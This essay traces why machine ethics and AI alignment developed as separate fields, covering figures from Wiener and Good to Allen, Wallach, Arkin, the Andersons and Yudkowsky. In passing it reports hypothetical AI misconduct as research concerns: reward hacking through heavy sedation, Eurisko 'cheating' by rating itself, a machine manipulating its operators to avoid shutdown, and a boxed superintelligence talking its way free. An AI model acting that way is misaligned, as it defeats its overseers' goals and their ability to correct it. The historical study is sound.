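# Why machine ethics and AI alignment developed as separate communities

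## What the two fields are and how we know they were separate

Machine ethics, which some of its practitioners call machine morality, is research on building machines whose own decisions take moral considerations into account. AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the goals that their designers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Both fields try to get acceptable behaviour out of a machine that acts without a person directing each step. Yet from about 2000 to 2020 different people worked on them, with different fears, formal tools, places of publication and sources of funding.

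Suppose a care robot in a nursing home looks after a man with severe cognitive impairment who fights off a treatment he needs and may hurt himself or somebody nearby. Whether the robot should sedate him, restrain him or let him refuse is a machine ethics question. Yaacov (2025) works through a version of it in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*. Concern for consequences favours quick sedation, respect for autonomy counts against it, and an ethics of good character rules out harsh restraint. Yaacov proposes a compromise that combines as little sedation as possible with gentle guidance and reassurance.

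Now suppose engineers train the same robot by rewarding it whenever its sensors register a calm resident. The robot might learn that heavy sedation earns the most reward, and how to prevent this is an alignment question. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on the measure its designers chose but defeats the measure's purpose.

A machine can achieve one of these aims without the other. A perfectly obedient machine might carry out a wicked order from its owner that a machine with good moral judgment might refuse. Yaacov argues that much alignment work wrongly treats following human preferences as the same as acting well. In his example, launching a weather balloon to collect data is a fine goal, but not if launching from any available site would destroy a village's only clean water. How much of alignment work this criticism applies to depends on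 how broadly one defines alignment. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) defines it to include fitting AI systems to human values as well as keeping them under human control. Under that definition, protecting the village's water is also an alignment problem.

### Agents, utility and moral agency

In computer science, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that make some goal more likely. Chess programs and self-driving cars are both agents, though the car operates in a much larger world. Much alignment research deals with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe these agents as usually having four parts: a policy, which determines what the agent does at a given moment; a reward signal, which is a number that defines its goal; an estimate of how good each situation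 is in the long run; and a model that predicts how the surroundings will respond.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number. An agent with such a function picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and *U(o)* is the number assigned to the outcome. For example, the designer of a robot that carries medicine down a corridor might give 10 points to medicine that arrives on time, 4 to medicine that arrives late, and −100 to knocking somebody over. Hurrying gets the medicine there on time 95 times in 100 and knocks somebody over the other 5 times, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Going slowly always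 makes the medicine late and scores 4, so the robot hurries. If the designer had given a collision −200, hurrying would have scored −0.5 and the robot would have gone slowly. The calculation has no separate test for recklessness, and anything the designer leaves out of the numbers doesn't affect the decision.

*Superintelligence* means a system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) preferred the term "optimization power" to "intelligence", because people associate intelligence with good character. Optimization power is the ability to reach goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A superintelligence with the goal of maximising the number of paperclips would be extremely good at getting them made, but nothing in the definition implies that it would be honest or ever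 decide there were enough. The "intelligence explosion" in the title is the hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI systems and capability rises rapidly.

An *artificial moral agent* (AMA) is a machine designed to recognise morally relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen placed such machines in the middle of a scale that runs from systems with little autonomy and little moral sensitivity up to human beings. They called this middle range functional morality. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik counted self-driving cars as functional moral agents because the cars can assess dangers to some extent while planning a route. An AMA need not be conscious or open to blame. Wallach (2010) compared it to a chess program, which can win a tournament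 without anyone giving it credit.

### AI ethics is a third community

AI ethics, the wider study of harms and duties in how people make and use AI, is distinct from both fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates issues that concern AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, from those that concern them as subjects. It places privacy, bias, opacity and employment in the first group and machine ethics and artificial moral agency in the second, with a separate heading for superintelligence.

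In the nursing home, an AI ethicist might ask whether the managers should buy the robot, who may watch its recordings, and what will happen to the care workers. None of these questions requires the robot to make a moral decision.

By 2021 Gabriel and Ghazavi could point to an active research community on fairness, accountability and transparency. It typically studied problems such as facial analysis software that performed poorly for women and non-white people, and racially biased recommendations about parole. This community is much larger than machine ethics. When later writers describe a quarrel between "ethics" and "safety", they often mean one between these researchers and people who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI. That is a different dispute, and evidence about it does little to explain why machine ethics and alignment developed separately, because researchers in both of those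 fields wanted to shape how the machine itself decides.

The word "alignment" does not by itself show which field a text belongs to. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe biased algorithms as cases of "social value misalignment", so the term can appear in a discussion of parole that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

### What participants wrote at the time

People on both sides described the split while it lasted. The clearest statement from machine ethics came in 2012, when Allen and Wallach answered critics of *Moral Machines* in a chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*. One complaint was that their book had neglected Friendly AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence with stable goals that are good for humanity. Allen and Wallach replied that two separate groups were working on the safety of robots and software, and that they had formed around different expectations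 of how sophisticated machines would become over the next twenty to fifty years. One was the machine ethics community. They called the other the singularitarians, after the "singularity", a hypothesised threshold beyond which machine intelligence far exceeds ours. Allen and Wallach's main example of this group was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

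Allen and Wallach belonged to one of the two groups they described. They doubted that anyone could yet use Friendly AI research, and Allen (2011) had already said in *The Future of Moral Machines* that he was sceptical about the singularity. Their talk of two groups may have served partly to excuse a gap in their book, but researchers in the other group drew the line in almost the same place.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, described the separation in a footnote to a 2017 chapter. They wrote that, in practice, two separate communities had been doing research on automated moral decision-making. The "AI risk" community concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could learn to operate in many domains, including ones nobody had designed them for. The machine ethics community typically worked on nearer applications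 of existing AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy were explaining why they had left out machine ethics papers that seemed too narrow for their purposes, including most of the work on military robots, so the omission is itself a small example of the separation. The footnote is not wholly independent evidence, because it cites Allen and Wallach's chapter, though it also cites a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman and colleagues that predates that chapter.

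The bluntest description of the separation comes from the wiki shared by LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI risk community writes, and the Alignment Forum, its more technical counterpart. An earlier version of TerminalAwareness's entry there, *Machine Ethics*, described machine ethics and Friendly AI as "presently disjoint", with some informal efforts to bridge the gap. It identified one obstacle as some machine ethicists' belief in moral universalism, the view that the same moral standards hold for everyone. It also predicted that more machine ethicists would turn to general AI as superintelligence approached.

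Somebody later deleted the passage. *Machine Ethics* no longer mentions two fields, and instead of making the prediction, it now advises humanity to work on machine ethics for general AI before superintelligence arrives. The deletion is only weak evidence that the gap between the fields had closed, because the new text still describes machine ethics as work on simple, narrow programs.

Some evidence suggests the two fields were less separate. In a December 2008 talk, Wallach introduced *Moral Machines* as the first book to map a new field. He gave six names for that field, including "machine ethics", "robo-ethics" and "friendly AI". An article in Philosophy Now gives nearly the same list. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing from the risk side, also borrowed the other field's term when they said they were looking for a "machine ethics" fit for an intelligence explosion.

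Machine ethics and AI alignment probably did not split from a single field between 2008 and 2012. Wallach's list names a topic, and two groups can work on the same topic without working together. He already saw two literatures in his 2008 talk, where he read out a passage from the book complaining of a "flood" of writing about speculative futures, compared with which the articles on building moral decision-making into machines were a drop in the bucket. The shared labels do show that neither side thought the other was working on an unrelated problem.

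All of this evidence is testimony, so a check that doesn't rest on anyone's impressions, such as counts of who writes papers with whom, would be useful. Later testimony agrees with the earlier. Yaacov writes that the fields developed along "largely independent trajectories" over two decades and have recently begun to converge. Vishwanath and Slavkovik call them "two disparate research fields" that intersect in places, and complain that people now use the two names interchangeably. All three writers argue for bringing the fields together, so they have some reason to emphasize how separate the fields have been.

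The sources agree much less about how the fields differed. Allen and Wallach thought the difference lay in their forecasts, while the wiki's editors pointed to a belief about the nature of morality. Yaacov says machine ethics has its roots in moral theory and alignment grew out of technical safety concerns. Vishwanath and Slavkovik add a difference in outlook. They describe alignment researchers as pessimistic about AI and machine ethicists as hopeful that centuries of moral philosophy can make it good.

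### Wiener's warning

The fields also have a common ancestor. In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture that *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with programs that learn, such as checkers programs that could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. Because such machines also work faster than people can follow, we may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished, when criticism is useless. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

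Wiener also warned that machines could carry out instructions too literally. He retold *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if we cannot intervene once a machine has started, we must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want and not a showy imitation of it.

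Alignment researchers have claimed this sentence for their field. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote it on their first page, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik date the field from it. Wiener's connection to machine ethics is less direct. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, says that Wiener began to write and lecture on the social and ethical challenges of computing soon after the Second World War, which makes him a forebear of computer ethics in general. But the 1960 article is also relevant to machine ethics, because in it Wiener called the control of intelligent machines a moral problem and likened it to slavery. He wrote that we want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

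Wiener also feared both a near danger, to the owner of the bottle factory, and a distant one, that machines might come to dominate people. He wrote that machines could outperform us at particular tasks without surpassing human intelligence. Half a century later, one group was studying machines roughly like the bottle factory's and another was studying machines that might dominate us, and the two groups had little to do with each other.

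The subject matter alone does not account for that. The candidate causes are these, and some of them, the separate journals and funders above all, could as easily be results of the split:

- Machine ethicists expected modest machines and the AI risk community expected superintelligence, so they feared different harms.
- The founders came from different places: philosophy, logic and robotics for machine ethics, and a circle of people worried about superintelligence for alignment.
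- One group pictured an artificial moral agent and the other a powerful optimizer with a utility function.
- They published in different venues and seldom had to answer each other's reviewers.
- Different funders paid for the work.
- Each had reasons to think the other's approach would fail, or would not matter.

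## How machine ethics began in philosophy, logic and robotics

Machine ethics grew out of philosophy, logic and robotics, and several of its founders were already known for other work. Colin Allen studied animal minds. James Moor of Dartmouth College was a pioneer of computer ethics, which deals with how people ought to use computers. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech had spent nearly 25 years working on robots. In the first decade of the 2000s, all three began asking how a machine could take right and wrong into account. That question already applied to existing machines, so the researchers could work on it without first forming an opinion about superintelligence.

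### Philosophers ask whether ethics can be computed

Allen became involved after an AI journal invited him to write an article on anything he liked, because he had written software for teaching logic. He came across a comment by a leading AI researcher that AI researchers needed philosophers to tell them how to build machines that act ethically. When he looked for existing work on the subject, he found very little. Some twenty years later, Allen said on a Carnegie Council podcast that he could no longer find the comment, but thought it came from somebody like Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, two founders of AI.

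Allen was not an ethicist, as he stressed in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (Allen 2010), so he brought in Gary Varner, a colleague who was. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000.

They wanted to know whether a computer could carry out an ethical theory such as Jeremy Bentham's or Immanuel Kant's. Bentham held that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A program that followed his theory would have to predict how each available action would affect everyone involved, then add up the pleasure and pain. Allen objects that even with perfect information, there isn't enough time to compute all the consequences of an action.

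Allen and Wendell Wallach later called this method of deriving rules for the machine from an explicit theory the top-down approach. In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour from examples, training or simulated evolution. Allen recalls that "Prolegomena" had already concluded that neither approach would work alone and that a useful system would have to combine them.

The paper also proposed a Moral Turing Test. In Turing's original test, people try to tell a computer's conversation from a human being's. In the introduction to their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wrote that a machine would pass the moral version if it gave correct answers to ethical dilemmas and perhaps justified them.

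Moor approached machine ethics from computer ethics. He was most interested in what he called explicit ethical agents, machines that work out the best action for themselves, much as a chess program works out a move. He gave three reasons for trying to build them: ethics matters, machines were gaining autonomy, and the attempt would teach us something about ethics. The obstacles he listed were our limited understanding of ethics and of learning, and computers' lack of common sense. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, he wrote that robots might someday be good ethical decision-makers, "at least in limited situations".

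Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a theory that a machine could use. She rejected theories built on a single absolute duty, including Bentham's, and turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. Each one binds us unless a weightier one overrides it. For instance, we may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross never gave a rule for deciding which duty takes priority. Anderson proposed to learn one from cases where people had clear intuitions about the right answer.

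She answered the objection that ethicists disagree by restricting the machine's job. Machines work in narrow domains, she argued, so their ethical theory need not cover every dilemma, and where experts disagree about what is right, people should not let machines act on their own. This is sensible advice for a robot that hands out pills, but it also let her leave aside machines whose jobs had no such limits.

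Allen tried to stay with what was likely to happen "in the next decade or so". He was more pessimistic than those who predicted a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years, but said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren weren't surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can. He set that longer-term prospect aside because computers were already approving credit card transactions, allocating hospital resources and guarding national borders, and most of the ones making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account.

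### Programs and proofs

Michael Anderson, of the University of Hartford, supplied the working programs, which took cases that people had already judged and extracted a general principle about which duty should prevail. By 2010 one such principle was running on Nao, a small humanoid robot that had to choose between reminding a patient again to take a medicine and accepting the patient's refusal. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) called Nao, as far as they knew, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. They conceded that it could choose among only a few options. They counted it as progress that the program ran and that the robot could cite its principle if asked to justify itself.

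Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute wanted a guarantee that robots would behave morally. Bringsjord (2006) argued for this in slides titled *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* He expected robots in hospitals, on battlefields and in law enforcement, and warned that if they behaved immorally "we are killed, or worse". He asked how engineers could ensure that these robots always acted correctly, and how they could know this in advance, with reasons set out in clear English.

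His group looked for the answer in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Take a simplified case of a hospital robot. Write *Oφ* for "it is obligatory that φ". An action is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it:

$$P\varphi \;\equiv\; \neg O \neg \varphi$$

Now suppose the hospital's code includes the rule that if a patient depends on a ventilator, the robot must not switch it off:

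$$\text{Depends}(p) \rightarrow O\,\neg\,\text{SwitchOff}(p)$$

If the robot is also given the fact that patient *p* depends on the ventilator, it can derive an obligation not to switch the machine off, so by the definition above, switching it off is not permitted. A computer can check every step, and a person can read the steps as an explanation. A robot built to act only when it can prove that an action is permitted would leave the ventilator on. It would also refrain from any action the code didn't cover, because the absence of a prohibition doesn't prove that an action is permitted.

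A proof can guarantee that an action fits the code, but not that the code is good or that the patient really depends on the ventilator.

The Rensselaer group's work came closer than other early work in machine ethics to the fears of the AI risk community. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) suggested that formal logic could prevent "doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world". But they opened with an ordinary problem. They expected hospitals to use robots to administer medications, carry out tests and perform surgery, and they noted that robots were already finding their way to the battlefield. Their method requires a code of conduct and a description of the robot's situation, but not a forecast of how intelligent robots will become.

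### Robots in war and in care homes

In an interview with Ubois, published by the Bassetti Foundation, Arkin explained how he became involved. He accepted an invitation to the first international workshop on the ethics of robotics, held in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004, and he created a course on robots and society. He had also recently seen a video that disturbed him during discussions with military colleagues. It showed an Apache helicopter attacking people whom the crew suspected of planting roadside bombs. Arkin did not object to the attack on the first two, but he thought that what followed came close to violating the Geneva Convention. The video did not involve a robot, he said, "but it could have".

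Arkin raised the subject while sitting on a panel that was setting the US Army's research direction in robotics. The panel encouraged him to submit a proposal, which the Army funded. He told Ubois that he wanted new technology to obey the existing laws of war and had no intention of creating new ethics for the battlefield. Governments had already agreed on these laws, so he did not have to choose an ethical theory, as philosophers did. He could also judge success by whether robots followed the laws better than human soldiers. Arkin called this "a relatively low bar", since reports from Iraq had found that some soldiers were ready to abuse civilians and that many would not report a comrade for a war crime.

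One result was the *ethical governor*, a component that checks a proposed use of lethal force against a set of constraints. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) requires each constraint to have a logical form drawn from propositional or deontic logic. If the governor steps in, it notifies the robot's planning system, which can then look for another plan, and warns the human operator of a possible violation. Arkin also planned a "responsibility advisor", which would require an identifiable person to accept responsibility before the robot could act. He was responding to philosophers such as Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, who argued that nobody would be to blame for a robot's war crime and that using such robots was therefore unethical. The conclusion of Arkin's 2007 technical report, quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military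 Robots* (Schneier, 2008), calls these first steps "very preliminary".

Arkin's teaching covered the argument that robotics might end in human extinction, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had made famous in 2000 with the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Arkin told Ubois that most people in his field thought the idea of giving up robotics research for that reason was "quite a bit over the top", but that they had to be able to answer it. He worried most about a gradual increase in autonomy, with no sudden event to alert people, and about the accidents and misuse that might come with it.

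Other roboticists had similar misgivings about military work. Bekey (2010) recalled that he took several large US Defense Department contracts and grants in the 1990s, grew increasingly uncomfortable about military robots, and later joined the Robotics and Automation Society's committee on robot ethics.

Robots for the home and the nursing ward raised milder problems. Arkin had advised Sony on Aibo, its robot dog. This troubled one of his daughters more than his work for the Pentagon did, because Aibo's designers intended people to grow attached to it. The Andersons had a similar objection to a demonstration video of a care robot then in production. In the video, the robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and lectures her on taking her medicine, while a relative watches over the internet, perhaps without her knowledge. When she later has company and tells the robot to go away, it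 replies "You don't love me anymore" and slinks off.

This robot did little more than set and deliver reminders, but the Andersons still thought it intruded on the woman's autonomy and privacy and invited her to expect love from something that couldn't give it. Critics had called it premature to worry about the ethics of autonomous machines. The Andersons thought the concern was overdue, and they considered the problems with even this simple robot sufficient evidence.

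### The symposium of 2005

Some of these people already knew one another. Allen, Wallach and the Andersons had all taken part in workshops on ethical decision-making in humans and machines, held from 2002 at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a fall symposium on machine ethics that aimed to give the field common goals. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen were its cochairs (AAAI, 2005). The Andersons had planned the symposium as part of a research project, *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics*. The project's summary described machine ethics as a concern since the start of the twentieth century that had received "little serious scientific effort".

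The AAAI contents list has nineteen papers and a preface. Moor wrote on the nature and importance of machine ethics, Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit on top-down and bottom-up approaches, the Andersons and Armen on programming two ethical theories, and Bringsjord's group on deontic logic. Robotics was mostly a subject of the papers. They included a plan for a household robot that would run on utilitarian principles and a discussion of social robots, but no title mentions weapons. Arkin had entered the field through Sanremo and the Army. Logic's influence on his work is visible four years later, in the ethical governor's constraints.

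None of the titles mentions superintelligence either, although Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted a paper on it, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*. Hibbard (2005) argued that intelligent machines threatened to end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among people, and with it a long trend toward social equality. Since we can design a machine's motives, he wanted a broad political movement in favour of regulating them.

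The symposium rejected Hibbard's paper and offered him a poster and a short abstract instead. He blamed poor reviewing in a note of protest, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He also knew of another rejected paper, by a well-known writer on AI ethics, on the practical challenges intelligent machines would pose for society. He complained that Bringsjord had discussed Joy's warning only to rebut it, and described Bringsjord as very sceptical that intelligent machines were possible.

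Hibbard also complained that, apart from one paper on neural networks, everyone who discussed how to implement machine ethics did so in terms of logic. He thought designers should put ethics into the values that reinforce a machine's behaviour, since whatever the machine learned from experience could override rules written in logic. He overstated the uniformity of the programme. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki's contribution was about statistics, and the Andersons describe the pair's idea as mining the web for what people have considered acceptable. Still, Hibbard was objecting in 2005 that machine ethics had left out learning from reward, which later became central to alignment.

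This account comes from a rejected author, and the organisers did offer him a poster, which is evidence against their wanting to keep the topic out. Still, a paper about superintelligence was submitted to the field's founding meeting and did not get a full place on the programme.

### Two books

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen asked whether the world needs artificial moral agents, whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design such agents. Most of the book is about design, including top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, the role of emotions, and research that copies the structure of human thinking. Wallach and Allen argued that the need was already real, citing the 2003 power blackout in the United States, when software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene.

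Wallach has said that the book treated human-level machines as a distant aspiration. Privately, Allen believed that a machine could in principle have full moral agency, and Wallach doubted it. They wrote only what both could accept, which Wallach now considers perhaps one of the book's greatest failings. This did little harm at the time, because their advice about the next generation of software did not depend on who was right. Even their near-term forecasts could go wrong. The book described the poor state of speech recognition, and Allen remembers that Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone about 18 months after publication.

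Peter Danielson, who had written a book about artificial morality, reviewed *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He called it a fine introduction but thought its treatment of design owed more to philosophy than to engineering. *Moral Machines* had concluded that a machine could not apply top-down theories fast enough to decide in real time. In response, Danielson cited work by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody takes an action that kills one. Research had shown that people from very different backgrounds largely agree about these cases, and that their judgments fit the principle of double effect, which allows some harms as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote that principle into a logic program that could also explain its choices.

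Danielson also suspected that the authors' interest in autonomy had led them to overlook simpler remedies. He pointed out that elevators are a kind of robot train, and that they have no trolley problems because they run in enclosed shafts. The point applies to much of machine ethics, since a machine that people can fence in or supervise may not need moral judgment. He suggested modeling robots on dogs, which can learn some rules while their owners remain responsible for them.

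*Machine Ethics* (2011) is a collection of papers. Its five parts cover the nature of the field, its importance, objections to it, ways of building ethical machines, and visions of the future. Its contributors include Bringsjord, Moor, Allen and Wallach, as well as critics of the whole project. Even the contributors who built systems had different goals. Susan Leigh Anderson ultimately wanted a machine that reasons about ethics for itself, but Bruce McLaren and some others were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions.

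The collection also shows that some machine ethicists considered superintelligence. J. Storrs Hall's chapter predicted that computers would eventually do anything a human can and might become more intelligent than we are, so we had better have "taught them well their responsibilities toward us". The Andersons credit Hall with introducing the expression "machine ethics" in 2000, but most people in the field went on to work on machines that would not surpass human intelligence.

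### Learning about ethics by programming it

The founders also wanted to improve ethics itself. Moor had listed this among his reasons for building explicit ethical agents, and the Andersons liked to quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2006 remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest". They argued in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, that computerised decision-making might even lead to new ethical theories, because AI researchers force everyone to examine the details of applying a theory to a particular case. An ethicist can write that a doctor should balance a patient's welfare against the patient's autonomy without saying how much of one outweighs how much of the other, but a programmer has to decide. Ross had given no rule for settling conflicts between duties, so the Andersons' own programs had to supply one.

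Allen and Varner found from their attempt that ethical theory was too abstract to give an engineer the specific advice a design requires. Allen came to see building artificial moral agents as partly a project of self-evaluation, since many of a machine's limitations would come from our failure to understand what makes us moral agents.

In a later talk, Wallach called human moral decision-making the subtext of *Moral Machines* and thought it may have been more important than the explicit subject. The book had to discuss emotions, empathy and the ability to understand what other people are thinking, because writers on human ethics can take these for granted but a robot has none of them unless somebody builds them in. A crude robot was as useful as a sophisticated one for studying human moral decision-making, and perhaps more useful, since its failures would show which human abilities the theories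 had left out.

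## How alignment began among people worried about superintelligence

The founders of alignment research started from an argument about machines more intelligent than people, and had little interest in crude robots. The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The explosion wouldn't necessarily be fast or go very far, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Much of the paper is about how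 a brain might store memories and represent meaning, because Good thought people would need to understand this better before they could build such a machine.

Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Most alignment research is about how to meet that condition.

I. J. Good returned several times to the problem of controlling superintelligent machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes his 1959 remark that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good explained why being ready to switch off the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and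 later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

In 1982 Good asked how anyone could design an "ethical machine" when philosophers had not solved their main problems in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. But people would need to trust the machine before they asked. Yudkowsky later made a similar proposal and worked mostly on this problem.

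### From a mailing list to an institute

In the 1990s, transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, developed these ideas furthest. Many of them wrote to the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Muehlhauser says the list hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others later developed in public. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so an outsider such as Colin Allen could not have cited them even if he had known where to find them.

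The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

Yudkowsky co-founded SIAI in 2000, when he was twenty, hoping to build a superintelligent AI and work out how to make it safe. He had only just accepted that safety was a problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled believing at sixteen that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process "and wave it cheerily on its way", a mistake he did not admit until he was twenty.

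Yudkowsky's first long answer began as a section of a paper on how to program a superhuman AI. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he told the extropians list that the "small subpaper" he had promised the previous September was now more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. SIAI formally published the subpaper that June.

SIAI traced its mission to Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with his 1965 argument. But Good is missing from the reference list of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which SIAI published in June. The list has twenty entries, including six works of fiction, several works on evolutionary psychology and nanotechnology, and Bill Joy's essay. So people connected Good to Yudkowsky partly in hindsight. The list also contains no machine ethics, although "Prolegomena"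 had come out the year before. There was very little machine ethics to cite in 2001, so this omission means less than later ones.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky meant "Friendly AI" to cover any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, not only a superintelligence. But he designed for the hardest case, much as engineers design a bridge for more traffic than anyone expects. He assumed that an AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, rewrite its own mind and have no need of human cooperation, so its programmers had to avoid even one irrecoverable error. He thought a method that worked for such an AI would probably also work for one that ran a city's traffic, but that the reverse might not be true.

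The stakes also differed. A traffic controller is responsible for a few million drivers and pedestrians, while a superintelligence could affect billions of people. Yudkowsky wrote that, on a strict count, a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence should weigh as much as the certainty of a traffic controller. (A thousandth of six billion people is six million.) He thought stakes should count as well as probabilities, though he did not accept the arithmetic as a complete guide to what to work on.

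Yudkowsky divided building a Friendly AI into three problems. *Content* means getting a particular decision right, *acquisition* means building an AI that can learn what is right, and *structure* means building an AI that wants to learn it. He thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, and an AI that wants to find and fix them can recover from a bad moral rule, but without that desire, a single bad rule may be permanent. He therefore objected that Friendly AI did not consist of "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow".

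In these terms, the Andersons' later programs, which learned from cases, dealt with content and acquisition. Nobody needed to ask whether the Nao robot would resist being taught, because it could not rewrite its own goals or stop its programmers from changing them.

Alignment researchers have long been concerned with a structural failure that Yudkowsky called the wirehead problem, after a Larry Niven story about people who run electric current through the pleasure centres of their brains. An AI has this problem when an internal indicator of success replaces the goal it was supposed to measure. This had already happened in the 1980s in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules of thumb, when part of the program "cheated" by assigning value to itself.

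Yudkowsky still had to give the AI some moral goals, so he assumed what he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings and avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration. This leaves most moral questions to individuals, which he said simplified them enormously, but it is itself a fairly libertarian moral theory.

### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

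Three years later Yudkowsky had changed his mind about individual volition. His new proposal starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knows this would not simply hand over box A, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky called this hypothetical choice Fred's *volition*, as distinct from his actual decision to ask for box A.

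Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to do the same for everyone at once. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then look for agreement among those wishes, taking into account predictions that were too uncertain, people whose wishes contradicted themselves, and conclusions too remote for our present selves to understand. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If it found no coherent set of wishes, it should stop visibly and safely.

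Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, only as a starting point. It would first work out what sort of system people would want in its place, which might be a legislative procedure, some other AI or no AI at all. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. He revised parts of the scheme while writing it up, left the revisions in the text, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

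Yudkowsky gave several reasons for not programming a moral philosophy into an AI. He said people who proposed "Four Great Moral Principles" for AIs never asked what would happen if they had got the principles wrong. A sincere American who set moral rules for all time in 1800 would have included some that horrify us, and our descendants may be equally horrified by ours. He also thought such principles work on human students only because the students already share the teacher's emotions and can fill in what the words leave out. An AI wouldn't have that background unless somebody built it in.

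The remaining reason was that any short list leaves things out. Suppose that what people care about really were a utility function, the sum of a great many components:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

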